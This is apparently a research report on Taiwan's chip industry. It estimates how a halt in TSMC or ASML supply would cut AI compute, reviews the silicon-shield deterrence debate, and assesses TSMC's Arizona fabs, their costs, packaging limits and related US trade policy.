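ASML's yearly sales through 2025 add up to roughly 320 EUV machines. The 65 or so it had capacity to build in 2026 would bring the total to about 385. If about half of these are in Taiwan, ASML would need more than two years at its planned 2027 output to replace them, even if no other customer received any. TSMC would also need new buildings and other machines, and would have to get its yield back up.

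### How far AI compute would fall behind

A simple model shows how the length of a stoppage matters. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute normally grows by a factor of g each year. If no new chips arrive for T years, the stock stays the same while the trend continues without it. The shortfall compared with the trend is:

shortfall = 1 − g^(−T)

The total computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, to the equivalent of roughly 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, according to Stanford's AI Index, as reported by the Taipei Times. At that rate, it would reach the equivalent of about 56 million H100s after another year. A complete halt in new supply would leave it at 17.1 million, which is about 39 million, or 70%, below the trend.

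Epoch AI found a slower rate for Nvidia's chips alone, whose computing power has grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since 2019. The table compares the two rates.

| Length of a complete halt | Shortfall at 2.3 times a year | Shortfall at 3.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three days, as after the 2024 earthquake | under 1% | 1% |
| 20 weeks, the length of a CSIS game | 27% | 37% |
| One year | 57% | 70% |
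| Three years | 92% | 97% |

Even with a 70% shortfall, people could use about as much AI as on the day of the halt, and perhaps more as developers made their models more efficient. But companies would have planned new products and larger training runs around chips that never arrived, so they would have to choose between using their existing chips to serve customers and using them to train new models.

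The model leaves out chips already on their way to customers. TSMC had 90 days of inventory in early 2024, but much of that was probably unfinished wafers inside its fabs, which wouldn't help in a stoppage. Packaging happens about eight weeks before a finished chip ships, so packaged chips might keep the stock growing for two months if most of them were already outside Taiwan or could still get out. That would reduce the one-year shortfall from 70% to 63%.

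Chip failures would add slightly to the shortfall. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta attributed 220 interruptions to the GPUs or their memory. At that rate, about 9% of chips would have a fault in a year. Many would work again after a restart or repair, so 9% is a high estimate of permanent losses.

Factories outside Taiwan would also keep making some AI chips. If they supplied a tenth of the normal amount, the delayed effect and the failures would together leave AI compute about 60% below trend after a year. Their actual supply would depend on factories still under construction.

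The growth rate is the most uncertain part. AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, so the stock of AI computing power can't keep tripling every year for long. If the stock only doubled each year, a one-year halt would leave it 50% below trend.

Recovery would depend on what happened to the chip factories, or fabs, during the halt. If companies kept building fabs during a year-long halt and production then returned at the level it would have reached anyway, AI compute would be only 21% below trend a year after restarting. If production instead resumed where it had left off and grew at the old rate, the stock of AI compute would stay a year behind, or 70% below trend. A halt caused by damage to fabs would therefore be much more serious than a blockade of the same length.

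### If ASML stopped instead

If TSMC kept running but ASML delivered no machines in 2027, for example because of a fire at a critical supplier, the world would have about 385 EUV machines at the end of the year instead of 470, or 18% fewer. The loss of capacity would be somewhat larger because new machines are faster than old ones.

The effect on AI chips would probably be smaller and come later. It takes months to install a new machine in a fab and start using it in production. AI companies could also take wafers from phone makers, as they have done before, although they had less room to do so by late 2026.

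A long halt in ASML's deliveries would be much worse. If ASML's output would otherwise have grown by 30% a year through 2029, three years without deliveries would leave the world with 47% fewer EUV machines than expected. That is still about half the shortfall in AI compute that a three-year halt in Taiwan would cause.

Losing ASML's servicing could do damage sooner. Nobody has published a test of how long a fab can keep its EUV machines running without ASML, and the same is true of immersion machines. If a tenth of the remaining EUV machines stopped working every three months, 34% would be idle after a year (1 − 0.9⁴). TSMC's engineers might do better, but every advanced fab would have the same problem, so chip designers couldn't solve it by moving their orders to Samsung or Intel.

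### Who would lose most

American companies would lose the most new computing power because they buy most of it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They would also already have by far the most computing power when a stoppage began.

The leading AI laboratories might suffer less than AI computing as a whole. OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the rest of the world, and most AI compute probably still goes to other users. In a shortage, the laboratories could try to outbid those users for existing chips. Universities, start-ups and companies in poorer countries would then face the steepest price increases. If the laboratories come to use most of the world's compute within a few years, as Epoch AI thinks possible, they will have much less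 to gain by outbidding others.

If SMIC kept running, China would slowly gain ground on the United States. Huawei produces less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, which accounts for about 60% of the world total, so Huawei provides at most about 2.4% of the world's new supply. When the world's stock of compute grows 3.3-fold in a year, the new supply is 2.3 times the stock at the start of that year. A year of Huawei's production would therefore add at most about 5.5% to the existing stock (0.024 × 2.3).

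After a one-year halt, American companies would therefore still have far more AI compute than Chinese ones. The gap could narrow considerably over several years, especially if Huawei got enough memory to expand. This would matter most in a close race, where one side was about to train a decisive model and the other couldn't yet do so.

SMIC might not keep running in a blockade or war, because the United States and its allies would probably stop selling China photoresist, memory, and the spare parts its Dutch lithography machines need. Chinese companies would also lose the Nvidia chips they can still buy and the phone processors TSMC makes for them. An earthquake wouldn't bring sanctions on China, so it would give Chinese chipmakers a clearer advantage than a war would, though probably a brief one.

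### What the economic estimates include

In December 2022 the Rhodium Group, an American research firm, estimated that a blockade of Taiwan would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. Rhodium assumed that Taiwan's trade with the rest of the world would stop, and left out sanctions, military action and many indirect effects. The largest item was up to $1.6 trillion a year in lost revenue at companies that need Taiwanese chips.

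In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost around $10 trillion, or about 10% of the world's annual output. Its model combined the loss of chips with disrupted shipping, trade barriers between China and the West, and falling financial markets. In the first year, Taiwan's economy would shrink by 40%, China's by 16.7% and the United States' by 6.7%. It estimated that a blockade without a war would reduce world output by 5%.

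The two totals aren't directly comparable. Rhodium's is mainly lost sales, which can count the same chip several times, in the sales of a part, the car that contains it and the delivery service that uses the car. Bloomberg's is lost economic output, which avoids that double counting but depends on how governments and investors would react. Both are more useful as rough indications of scale than as forecasts.

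AI is only a small part of either estimate. Carmakers, phone makers and manufacturers of medical equipment also need Taiwanese chips, often made on old nodes that aren't used for AI. One missing chip can prevent the sale of a car, so the lost sales can be hundreds of times the price of the chip. Much of Bloomberg's total comes from the breakdown of trade with China, which would happen in a war even if Taiwan made no chips.

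The AI industry has grown a great deal since both firms made their estimates, but its spending is still small by comparison. The four largest designers spent about $53 billion on components for AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI, or about 0.5% of Bloomberg's $10 trillion estimate. Even global AI investment, at nearly $1 trillion a year, is only about a tenth of that estimate.

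## Does the chip industry make an attack on Taiwan less likely?

A long halt in Taiwan's chip output would hurt China, the United States and most other economies. Many people in Taiwan hope that this prospect protects the island, and call this protection a silicon shield. Addison, the journalist who popularised the term, compared Taiwan's electronics to Kuwait's oil in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (2000). Addison thought that the United States had led the 1991 war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait mostly to protect the oil supply, and that it would very probably defend Taiwan for similar reasons.

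Taiwanese companies then moved much of their computer and phone assembly to China. In a 2009 documentary, Addison argued instead that China would hold back because an attack would hurt China itself. Intel's Andy Grove called this "the computing equivalent of mutually assured destruction", according to the Taipei Times. In *The Evolution of Taiwan's Silicon Shield* (2022), Addison thought both arguments still applied in their own way.

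Taiwanese leaders make both arguments too. In 2022 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said an invasion would leave its factories "non-operable" and cause economic turmoil on both sides, and he saw this as a deterrent, the Taipei Times reported. In June 2026 Taiwan's foreign minister addressed the American side of the argument in *Why Taiwan Holds the Key to the U.S.–China AI Superpower Race* (Lin, 2026). He called Taiwan the fulcrum of that race and told Washington that it could not keep its lead without Taiwanese hardware. President Lai Ching-te was less blunt when he spoke of "shared prosperity" with partner countries at a trade show that September, according to *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (AsiaOne, 2026).

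### How chips could affect Beijing's decision

The two mechanisms affect different parts of the decision. In a very simple model, Beijing attacks if:

p × V − C > −R

Here p is the chance that an attack succeeds, V is the value Beijing places on controlling Taiwan, C is the cost of attacking and R is the cost of leaving things as they are. Losing chips raises C, while the hope of capturing working fabs raises V. American help for Taiwan would lower p and raise C.

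Suppose V is 100, p is 60%, C is 70 and R is 5. An attack is worth 60 − 70 = −10, which is worse than the −5 from waiting, so Beijing waits. If Beijing expects to capture working fabs worth another 20, the attack is worth 60% × 120 − 70 = 2, and it attacks. If it expects to lose chips worth 15, the attack is worth −10 − 15 = −25, and it has more reason to wait.

If Beijing instead values Taiwan at 200, the attack is worth 50, or 35 after the loss of chips, so Beijing attacks either way. But if American intervention cuts the chance of success to 20%, the attack is worth 40 − 70 = −30. The numbers are invented, but they show why the two mechanisms need separate tests. The more Beijing wants Taiwan for political reasons, the less its decision depends on the lost chips and the more it depends on whether an attack would work.

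### What China would lose

Beijing claimed Taiwan long before Taiwan made chips. Sherry Hsiao, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, argues in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* that China's interest in unification doesn't depend on any economic benefit, and that Xi Jinping has tied his personal legacy to it.

Jared McKinney, who teaches at the US Air War College, thinks this objection misunderstands deterrence. In *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (2024), he accepts that Beijing's reasons for wanting Taiwan are political, but says they don't explain why it hasn't invaded. He argues that for 75 years Beijing has had more to lose than to gain by invading, and that chips are now part of that balance. He claims only an effect "on the margin", which is about as much as the model supports, because chips can decide the matter only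 when the other considerations are nearly balanced.

China's leaders have been willing to wait for Taiwan before. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal, recalls that Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger in 1975 that he wouldn't want Taiwan even if the United States handed it over at once, because it was full of counter-revolutionaries. It also points to goals that a damaging conquest could ruin, such as the Communist Party's plan to make China a "great modern socialist country" by 2049. But McKinney and Harris think waiting has become worse for Beijing as Taiwanese people have come to identify less with China.

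China also has fewer Taiwanese chips to lose than it did in 2021. McKinney argues that a war can't deprive China of chips that Washington already withholds in peacetime. Much of the threatened loss already happened when TSMC halted many Chinese orders in November 2026. Beijing may reduce its use of Taiwanese chips further. Hsiao reports that Chinese regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign foundries for advanced chips.

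In a war, China would still lose the Taiwanese chips made on older nodes, the Nvidia chips it may still buy, and the foreign parts and materials that its own fabs need. It would also lose much of its trade with the West, so it would have a strong economic reason to avoid a war even if it bought nothing from TSMC.

Economic loss doesn't always prevent wars, though. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) notes that trade did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022, and that Russia redirected its energy exports with manageable disruption. It also cites the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory that trade restrains leaders only while they expect it to continue. In the classic case, Japan seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies after the United States cut off Japan's oil in 1941.

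### Would captured fabs be a prize?

Some Chinese commentators have talked about TSMC in similar terms. Chen Wenling, an economist who had worked for China's State Council, called in June 2022 for seizing the company to secure China's industry. The columnist Chen Feng described Taiwan's chip industry as a possible springboard for China's economy. McKinney cites both as evidence that influential people in China see the fabs as a potential gain, but accepts that their comments don't establish what the leadership thinks.

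Unlike an oil field, a captured fab can't keep producing without deliveries and expert help from abroad. Pham and Scholten argue that if TSMC could make advanced chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, its fabs would invite an invasion. They think Taiwan is protected because TSMC also needs Dutch machines, German optics, American software and Japanese chemicals. They call this protection the "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields. On this view, ASML's monopoly helps protect Taiwan because the Netherlands could stop supplying and servicing captured machines.

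McKinney expects that Chinese engineers would eventually get a captured fab working well enough. Captured EUV machines would be useful even if they never printed another wafer, because they would give the team building China's EUV prototype far more ASML parts to work with. But this benefit would take years to lead to AI chips, and Chinese companies would have lost much of their foreign supply in the meantime.

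In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could disable EUV machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan, and that the Dutch government had run simulations of the risk. McKinney thinks Dutch involvement makes the threat more believable, since Taiwan would not have to act alone. However, a remote shutdown might fail if an attacker had already cut Taiwan's communications. If it worked, it would mainly hasten a failure that would probably happen anyway once servicing stopped.

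This assumes that foreign suppliers would refuse to work with the new owners. They almost certainly would after an invasion, but their refusal would be less certain after a takeover achieved through pressure, with little fighting. The Baker Institute (2024) includes such a takeover of TSMC among its scenarios and names it after the Škoda Works, the Czech arms maker that came under German control during the occupation of 1939. The fabs and their staff would be intact, and governments that badly needed chips would be tempted to let ASML keep servicing the machines.

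### The proposal to destroy the fabs

McKinney and Harris wanted to ensure that China could gain nothing from the fabs. They argued that the American threat of war was losing credibility as China's forces grew, and that Washington and Taipei should threaten economic punishment instead. The title *Broken Nest* comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest.

The best-known part of their plan was for Taiwan to threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded. They suggested a mechanism that would do this automatically once an invasion was confirmed, along with plans to evacuate the engineers. China's high-tech industries would then run short of chips during a war. As a precedent, they cited Sweden's threat to wreck its own iron mines if Germany invaded during the Second World War. They combined Taiwan's threat with sanctions, preparations for guerrilla resistance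 and a promise that the United States would not support formal independence for Taiwan, because they did not expect the threat to work alone.

Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office published a long rebuttal. A claim also spread that the United States planned to blow up TSMC, usually without the condition that China invade first. McKinney blames sources linked to China for much of this. Taiwanese officials also rejected the idea. Taiwan's security chief said in October 2022 that nobody needed to destroy the fabs, because TSMC couldn't run them without foreign suppliers. In 2023 the defence minister said Taiwan would not let the United States blow up TSMC.

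Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, objected that destroying TSMC would do $2 trillion of damage to the world economy within a year. McKinney replied that an invasion would already have caused enormous damage, and that Flournoy's objection seemed to assume that Americans would go on buying chips from an occupied Taiwan. *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, an article in The National Interest, argues that destroying TSMC could help China win because Taiwan's armed forces need advanced chips for their missiles. It recommends a chip embargo on China instead.

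McKinney and Harris admit that credibility is a serious weakness of the plan. Once Chinese troops had landed, Taiwan's leaders would have to destroy the country's most valuable industry, possibly while they still hoped to win. An automatic mechanism would solve that problem, but a false alarm could then destroy the fabs in peacetime. Disabling machines remotely is a better version of the threat, because ASML could presumably restore them afterwards.

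The plan would also weaken the other half of the silicon shield, the American incentive to defend Taiwan for its chips. If Taiwan destroyed its fabs at the start of an invasion, the United States would have no chip supply left there to defend. McKinney and Harris could accept this, since they wanted a deterrent that relied less on American forces. But a Taiwanese government that still hoped for American help would have good reason to keep the fabs running for as long as possible.

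### Would the United States fight for chips?

American officials have named chips as a reason to protect Taiwan, but rarely as the main one. In December 2021 a senior Pentagon official told the Senate that Taiwan's semiconductors were a key reason its security was "so important to the US", the Taipei Times reported. The Trump administration's National Security Strategy, published in December 2025, says Taiwan gets attention partly for its dominance in chips but mostly for its location, which separates north-east from south-east Asia. The strategy makes deterring a conflict over Taiwan a priority. The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy, published a month later, doesn't name Taiwan.

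*Thinking through America's baseline priorities on Taiwan* (Templeman, 2026) identifies four reasons that successive US administrations have given for supporting the island: geography, symbolism, economic interests and political interests. The United States has been Taiwan's main protector since 1950, 37 years before TSMC existed, so chips can't be the original reason for its support, though they could have strengthened it.

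The Trump administration has treated dependence on Taiwan mainly as a problem to reduce. In September 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted half of America's chips made at home. He told Taiwan that the United States would then be better able to defend it and would still depend on it for the other half. AsiaOne reports that in September 2026 Lutnick told CNBC that tariffs were coming for chip companies that don't manufacture in the United States. If TSMC's expansion in Arizona makes the United States less dependent on Taiwan, it will gradually weaken the American side of the silicon shield.

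Even if the United States depended heavily on Taiwan's chips, it might not fight, because fighting would not keep the chips coming. Addison's comparison with Kuwait does not hold on this point. Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 of Kuwait's oil wells, and crews put out the last fire within nine months. TSMC's fabs would probably stop soon after a war began, whoever won it, and replacing their EUV machines alone could take years. Chips therefore give Washington a much better reason to prevent a war, for example by arming Taiwan, than to join one.

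According to the Taipei Times, Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that fear of American intervention has long been what deterred China, and that Beijing could now see American indifference as an opportunity. American experts are divided on policy towards Taiwan. Brookings (2026) published papers by five authors, all of whom wanted that policy to change. One of them, Jennifer Kavanagh, argued for staying out of a war over the island.

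### Could dependence draw the United States into a war?

Lyle Goldstein fears that American dependence on Taiwan would draw the United States into defending it, as Addison hoped it would. Goldstein is a China specialist at Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, published in November, Goldstein (2026) welcomes TSMC's factories in Arizona but warns that they could give the United States a sizable economic interest in protecting Taiwan. He says the investment might come to look like "a large bribe". He argues that guarding TSMC's fabs cannot justify war with China, a highly motivated nuclear power, in its own neighbourhood.

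Pham and Scholten worry about the opposite effect, that building fabs at home will make Americans less willing to defend Taiwan. Both concerns could prove right at different times. For the next few years, the Arizona fabs will still rely on Taiwan for research and much of the packaging, so they add American investment without making the US independent of Taiwan. If the fabs later become self-sufficient, Goldstein's trap will largely disappear, along with much of America's reason to help Taiwan.

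Six months before Goldstein's article, Alexander Benard and David Feith argued for a firm American commitment in *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (The Wall Street Journal, 2026). They wrote that a country determined to win the AI race can't let its main rival control the industrial base the race depends on. Their argument counters Goldstein's claim that most Americans have only a secondary interest in Taiwan, because a long halt in Taiwan's chip output would badly set back American AI companies.

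But a large interest doesn't make war a good way to protect it. This is Goldstein's strongest point, and supporters of Taiwan can accept it and still support deterrence. According to *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026), Feith himself told a forum in Taipei in June that too little investment in Taiwan's defences would be a concern. Hsiao recommends that Washington use its dependence to make a business case for stability, both to Beijing and at home.

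### Does the AI race change the calculation?

The AI race could give Beijing a reason to attack other than capturing the fabs. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, point out that America's lead in AI rests largely on chips made in Taiwan, which China can't freely buy. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain an AI advantage they could never overcome, they might see an attack as a way both to win Taiwan and to stop the flow of chips. The temptation would be greatest before TSMC's American fabs can work independently, which Powers-Riggs and Bresnick did not expect before 2030.

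A country that only wants to deny chips to its rival could do so with a blockade or a few missile strikes, without invading or capturing an intact fab. Threatening to destroy TSMC would be counterproductive against such a country, because Taiwan would achieve the attacker's aim by carrying out the threat. The prospect that captured fabs would stop working wouldn't deter it either.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't predict such an attack. They expect politics to remain the most important factor, and list reasons for Xi to hold back, including a fragile economy and doubts about the readiness of China's armed forces. They also suggest that Beijing may think Americans have exaggerated hopes for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks.

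The denial strategy would also work slowly, because American companies would keep their large lead in AI compute for at least a year. An attack might therefore fail to stop a breakthrough that was only months away, and it could lead the US government to treat AI as a wartime project. An attack makes more sense for a Chinese leader who expects the race to last five or ten years, but that leader also has time to build up Huawei and SMIC without a war.

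Hsiao thinks the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. The American stake has grown. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system alone relies on 150 partners in Taiwan, and Hsiao doubts that American factories will be ready before the race reaches a decisive stage. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that if Taiwan became indispensable to AI as a whole, threatening it would encourage more countries to defend it.

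American dependence on Taiwan's chips gives Washington more reason to protect the island, but it also gives Beijing more to gain by cutting off the supply. Which effect is stronger depends mostly on how likely Beijing thinks American intervention is. The larger American stake should make Beijing more cautious if it expects the United States to fight, but if it expects the United States to stay out, the dependence mainly increases the damage it could do to a rival.

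### What outsiders know about Beijing's thinking

There is very little direct evidence of how Chinese leaders weigh the chip industry in decisions about Taiwan. But in a 2020 address quoted by Matthew Pottinger, a former American deputy national security adviser, Xi called for making foreign production more dependent on China to create a "powerful countermeasure and deterrent capability" against countries that cut off supplies. So Xi believes that dependence can restrain governments, though he was talking about foreign ones.

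The absence of a war over Taiwan is poor evidence for the silicon shield, the idea that the island's chip industry deters an attack. China also didn't invade in the decades before TSMC was founded, when it had little chance of getting an army across the strait. Since then, China's military has become much stronger, Taiwan's chip industry has grown, and American policy has changed several times, so the lack of an invasion doesn't show how much each of these mattered.

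Chinese policy on foundries is more informative than articles by economists and columnists. Hsiao argues that a government planning to seize TSMC for its chips would not be trying to make its AI companies independent of Taiwan. That is a fair point against the idea that China would attack to capture the fabs. But a government would want the same independence if it were preparing for a war and expected the fabs to stop working.

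## Can advanced chipmaking and lithography be replaced elsewhere?

The United States also wants to depend less on Taiwan, and TSMC is building a large campus near Phoenix, Arizona, to serve its American customers. In early December 2026, only one fab there was making chips, and it used a 4 nm process, while Nvidia's Rubin needs 3 nm. TSMC also had no American plant that could package the dies. ASML is even harder to replace than TSMC.

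### What TSMC has pledged

TSMC chose Phoenix in 2020 and planned to spend $12 billion there, according to its Arizona page. By 2024, the plan had grown to three fabs for $65 billion. TSMC added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026, bringing the total to $265 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

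Some news reports then counted the last $100 billion twice. On December 4, 2026, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, broke ground on the fifth Arizona fab with President Trump and spoke of an additional $100 billion. Trump said the total was now $365 billion, and *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) treated the money as new. But TSMC told Reuters that Wei meant the sum announced in July and that the total was still $265 billion (*TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*, Reuters, 2026). The White House kept using $365 billion, though TSMC's figure is better because TSMC is the one paying.

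The money is supposed to pay for a research centre and 12 factories, which the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) lists as ten wafer fabs and two packaging plants. But Wei told investors in July that the newest $100 billion would also pay for packaging plants, so there may be fewer than ten wafer fabs. The total is believable because it averages about $22 billion per factory, close to the usual price of a new fab.

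The July pledge has no deadline. When an analyst asked for a schedule, Wei said it would depend on the market, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion worldwide in 2026. If it spent half that amount in Arizona each year, it would take eight to nine years to spend $265 billion.

### What exists so far

TSMC's first Arizona fab has made 4 nm chips since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. TSMC has finished the second building and is installing machines. It expects to start 3 nm production there in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October 2026 investor call.

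| Arizona factory | State in early December 2026 | Process | Start of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 | Producing | 4 nm | Late 2024 |
| Fab 2 | Built, installing machines | 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Fab 3 | Under construction, machines due from September 2027 | 2 nm class | Probably the second half of 2028 |
| Fab 4 | Early construction | 2 nm class | No date |
| Fab 5 | Ground broken on December 4 | Not announced | No date |
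| First packaging plant | Early construction | Advanced packaging | No official date |
| Six more factories | Announced | 2 nm and newer, and packaging | No date |

The machine dates come from Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. The estimate for fab 3 assumes that fab 3 takes about as long as fab 2 to go from the first machines to volume production. At the December ceremony, TSMC also said the campus would make chips on A14, the node after 2 nm, but gave no date, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026).

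TSMC doesn't publish the output of each fab. In 2020 it planned 20,000 wafers a month for the first fab, and in 2022 it promised 600,000 a year from the first two together, or 25,000 a month each. According to Deutscher, Apple's Tim Cook said at the ceremony that the campus would have made more than 100 million Apple chips by the end of the year. If each chip measures about 1 cm², a wafer yields around 575 working chips, so Apple's order took about 175,000 wafers, or roughly 7,000 a month over two years. That fits a fab of the planned size that started slowly and also makes chips for AMD and Nvidia.

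TSMC said in 2025 that Arizona would have about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and beyond once the first six fabs were complete. Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) reports that construction of those fabs will continue beyond 2030, so the 30% figure is not a forecast for 2030, although it is often repeated as one. In January 2026 Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, expected the United States to have 15% of advanced capacity in 2030 and 20% in 2036, with Taiwan keeping the rest. The July pledge may raise the 2036 share, but a fab that TSMC starts in 2027 will add little by 2030.

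TSMC is also still expanding in Taiwan, where it plans 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants over the next several years, compared with five or six factories abroad. Two new 3 nm fabs in Tainan should start production, one in the first half of 2027 and the other in the first half of 2028. TSMC also expects its 2 nm capacity, all of it in Taiwan so far, to more than double in 2027.

### How much more an American wafer costs

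Morris Chang said in 2022 that making chips in the United States cost about 50% more than in Taiwan. In 2025 TechInsights put the extra cost of processing a wafer in Arizona at less than 10%, because most of the cost is machines, which are priced the same everywhere. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that year that the company's Arizona chips cost 5% to 20% more. Su's figure is the price a customer pays, which also depends on how much of the cost TSMC absorbs.

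TSMC's accounts suggest that the cost difference is still large. The company expects new overseas fabs to lower its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) by nearly two percentage points in 2026, and by three to four points in later years. Its 2026 revenue should be about $176 billion, so two points would be about $3.5 billion. TSMC doesn't say how much of its revenue comes from these fabs. If it were 5%, their margin would have to be around 28%, 40 points below Taiwan's 68%, and each dollar of sales would cost more than twice as much to produce.

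That doesn't contradict TechInsights, since a company has to pay for a new fab's buildings and machines before it has enough orders to fill the fab. TrendForce reported in December 2025 that investors expected high costs to hold back TSMC's American profits until the second fab was producing.

AI companies can easily afford the difference, because logic dies are a small part of an accelerator's component costs. Makers of cheap phones would find it harder to afford.

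### Why Arizona wafers still go to Taiwan

In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona. Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, needs CoWoS packaging, which TSMC does in Taiwan. The finished wafers are flown there, and many of the packaged chips return to the United States in servers. Freight costs little relative to the chips' value, but dies made in Arizona can't become AI processors unless Taiwan's packaging plants are running.

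A TSMC spokesperson confirmed in April 2026 that early work on the first Arizona packaging plant had begun, Phoenix Business Journal reports. Press reports put its opening in 2028 or 2029. Amkor, which has agreed to do CoWoS work for TSMC's customers, is building a plant in nearby Peoria and plans to start production in early 2028.

Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico. Its method, EMIB, connects dies through small silicon bridges set into the substrate, while CoWoS usually puts them on one large sheet of wiring. A chip designed for CoWoS would need new connections and months of testing before Intel could package it. Size is another obstacle. TSMC is mass-producing packages of about 43 cm², five times the largest area a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure, and Wei doubts that any competitor can do the same. TSMC is also working on packages nine and 14 times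 the single-exposure area.

### Could Arizona supply the logic dies for AI?

By wafer count alone, Arizona could have met most of AI's needs in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used about 12% of the wafers made at 3–5 nm, which works out to roughly 33,500 a month. If the first Arizona fab makes 25,000 a month, it could have supplied about three-quarters of that.

AI's share of wafers is probably above 12% now. High-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But that category also includes ordinary processors and network chips, and expensive chips make up a larger share of revenue than of wafers, so the 68% is a poor guide to AI's current share of wafers. The table assumes that AI's use of wafers grows by either 50% or 100% a year. It also assumes, optimistically, that each Arizona fab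 makes 25,000 wafers a month as soon as it opens.

| Year | AI's monthly use, growing 50% a year | AI's monthly use, doubling each year | Arizona's monthly capacity at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 33,500 | 33,500 | 25,000 |
| 2027 | 75,000 | 134,000 | 50,000 |
| 2028 | 113,000 | 268,000 | 75,000 |

If Apple and AMD gave up all their Arizona wafers, Arizona could then supply two-thirds of the wafers AI needs in 2028 if AI demand grows more slowly, or 28% if it grows faster. The first fab can't make 3 nm chips, so in an emergency today Nvidia would have to go back to making Blackwell chips. If TSMC eventually builds ten fabs of this size in Arizona, they would make 250,000 wafers a month, close to what the world made at 3–5 nm in 2025.

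Packaging and memory would limit production well before wafers did. At 29 working dies per wafer, the first fab could make 725,000 large AI dies a month, enough for about 360,000 two-die accelerators. About 16 Blackwell-class accelerators fit on one CoWoS wafer, so packaging the fab's monthly output would take nearly 23,000 CoWoS wafers. That is almost half of TSMC's average monthly CoWoS capacity in 2025, none of which was in the United States.

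With eight stacks each, these accelerators would also need 2.9 million HBM stacks a month, five times as many as Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks were using at the start of December. SK Hynix plans to package HBM in Indiana from 2028, but the memory chips inside will still come from Korea. Micron is building memory fabs in Idaho. A production halt in Taiwan would also stop TSMC's supply of base dies for HBM4 stacks, although Samsung makes its own.

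For now, Arizona's fabs would do little to keep AI chips coming if production in Taiwan stopped. Companies could store the dies made in Arizona or redesign some chips for Intel's packaging. From about 2028, Amkor and TSMC packaging plants could turn some of those dies into finished processors. The size of those plants will then matter more than the number of wafer fabs.

### Tariffs, tax credits and the trade agreement

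TSMC's customers want American capacity, and the US government has also paid and pressed TSMC to build it. In 2024 it awarded TSMC $6.6 billion in grants for the first three fabs. A 2025 law raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35% of the investment, which could be worth $7 billion on a $20 billion fab. As passed, the law covers only projects begun by the end of 2026. The deadline may be one reason TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab that December, before the third was finished.

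The trade agreement that the United States and Taiwan announced in January 2026 added to the pressure. Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government is to support another $250 billion through credit guarantees. The U.S. Department of Commerce now calls the second sum "additional Taiwan investment", but a guarantee only covers a lender's losses, and companies still have to find projects worth borrowing for. The department attributes TSMC's July pledge to the agreement, while Wei mentioned demand from American customers as well as government support. The agreement and customer demand probably both played a part, since TSMC was short of capacity everywhere.

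The agreement also links chip tariffs to construction. A company building a fab in the United States may import chips equal to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying the tariffs. Once the fab is running, the limit falls to 1.5 times. For a fab of 25,000 wafers a month, that means 62,500 wafers' worth of imports during construction and 37,500 afterwards. A company can keep the larger allowance only by starting another fab.

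The tariffs have been narrow so far. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced AI chips but exempted those for American data centres. Lutnick was still promising broader tariffs in September. The threat of tariffs works best on a company like TSMC, which has large sales in the United States and most of its factories elsewhere.

### Taiwan's limit and Taiwan's argument

Taiwan requires overseas fabs to stay one or two generations behind those at home. Whether TSMC's Arizona site will meet that requirement depends on how officials count generations. When its second fab starts making 3 nm chips in 2027, TSMC will have been making 2 nm chips in Taiwan for almost two years, so Arizona will be one generation behind. It will be two behind if officials count A16, an improved 2 nm process, as a separate generation.

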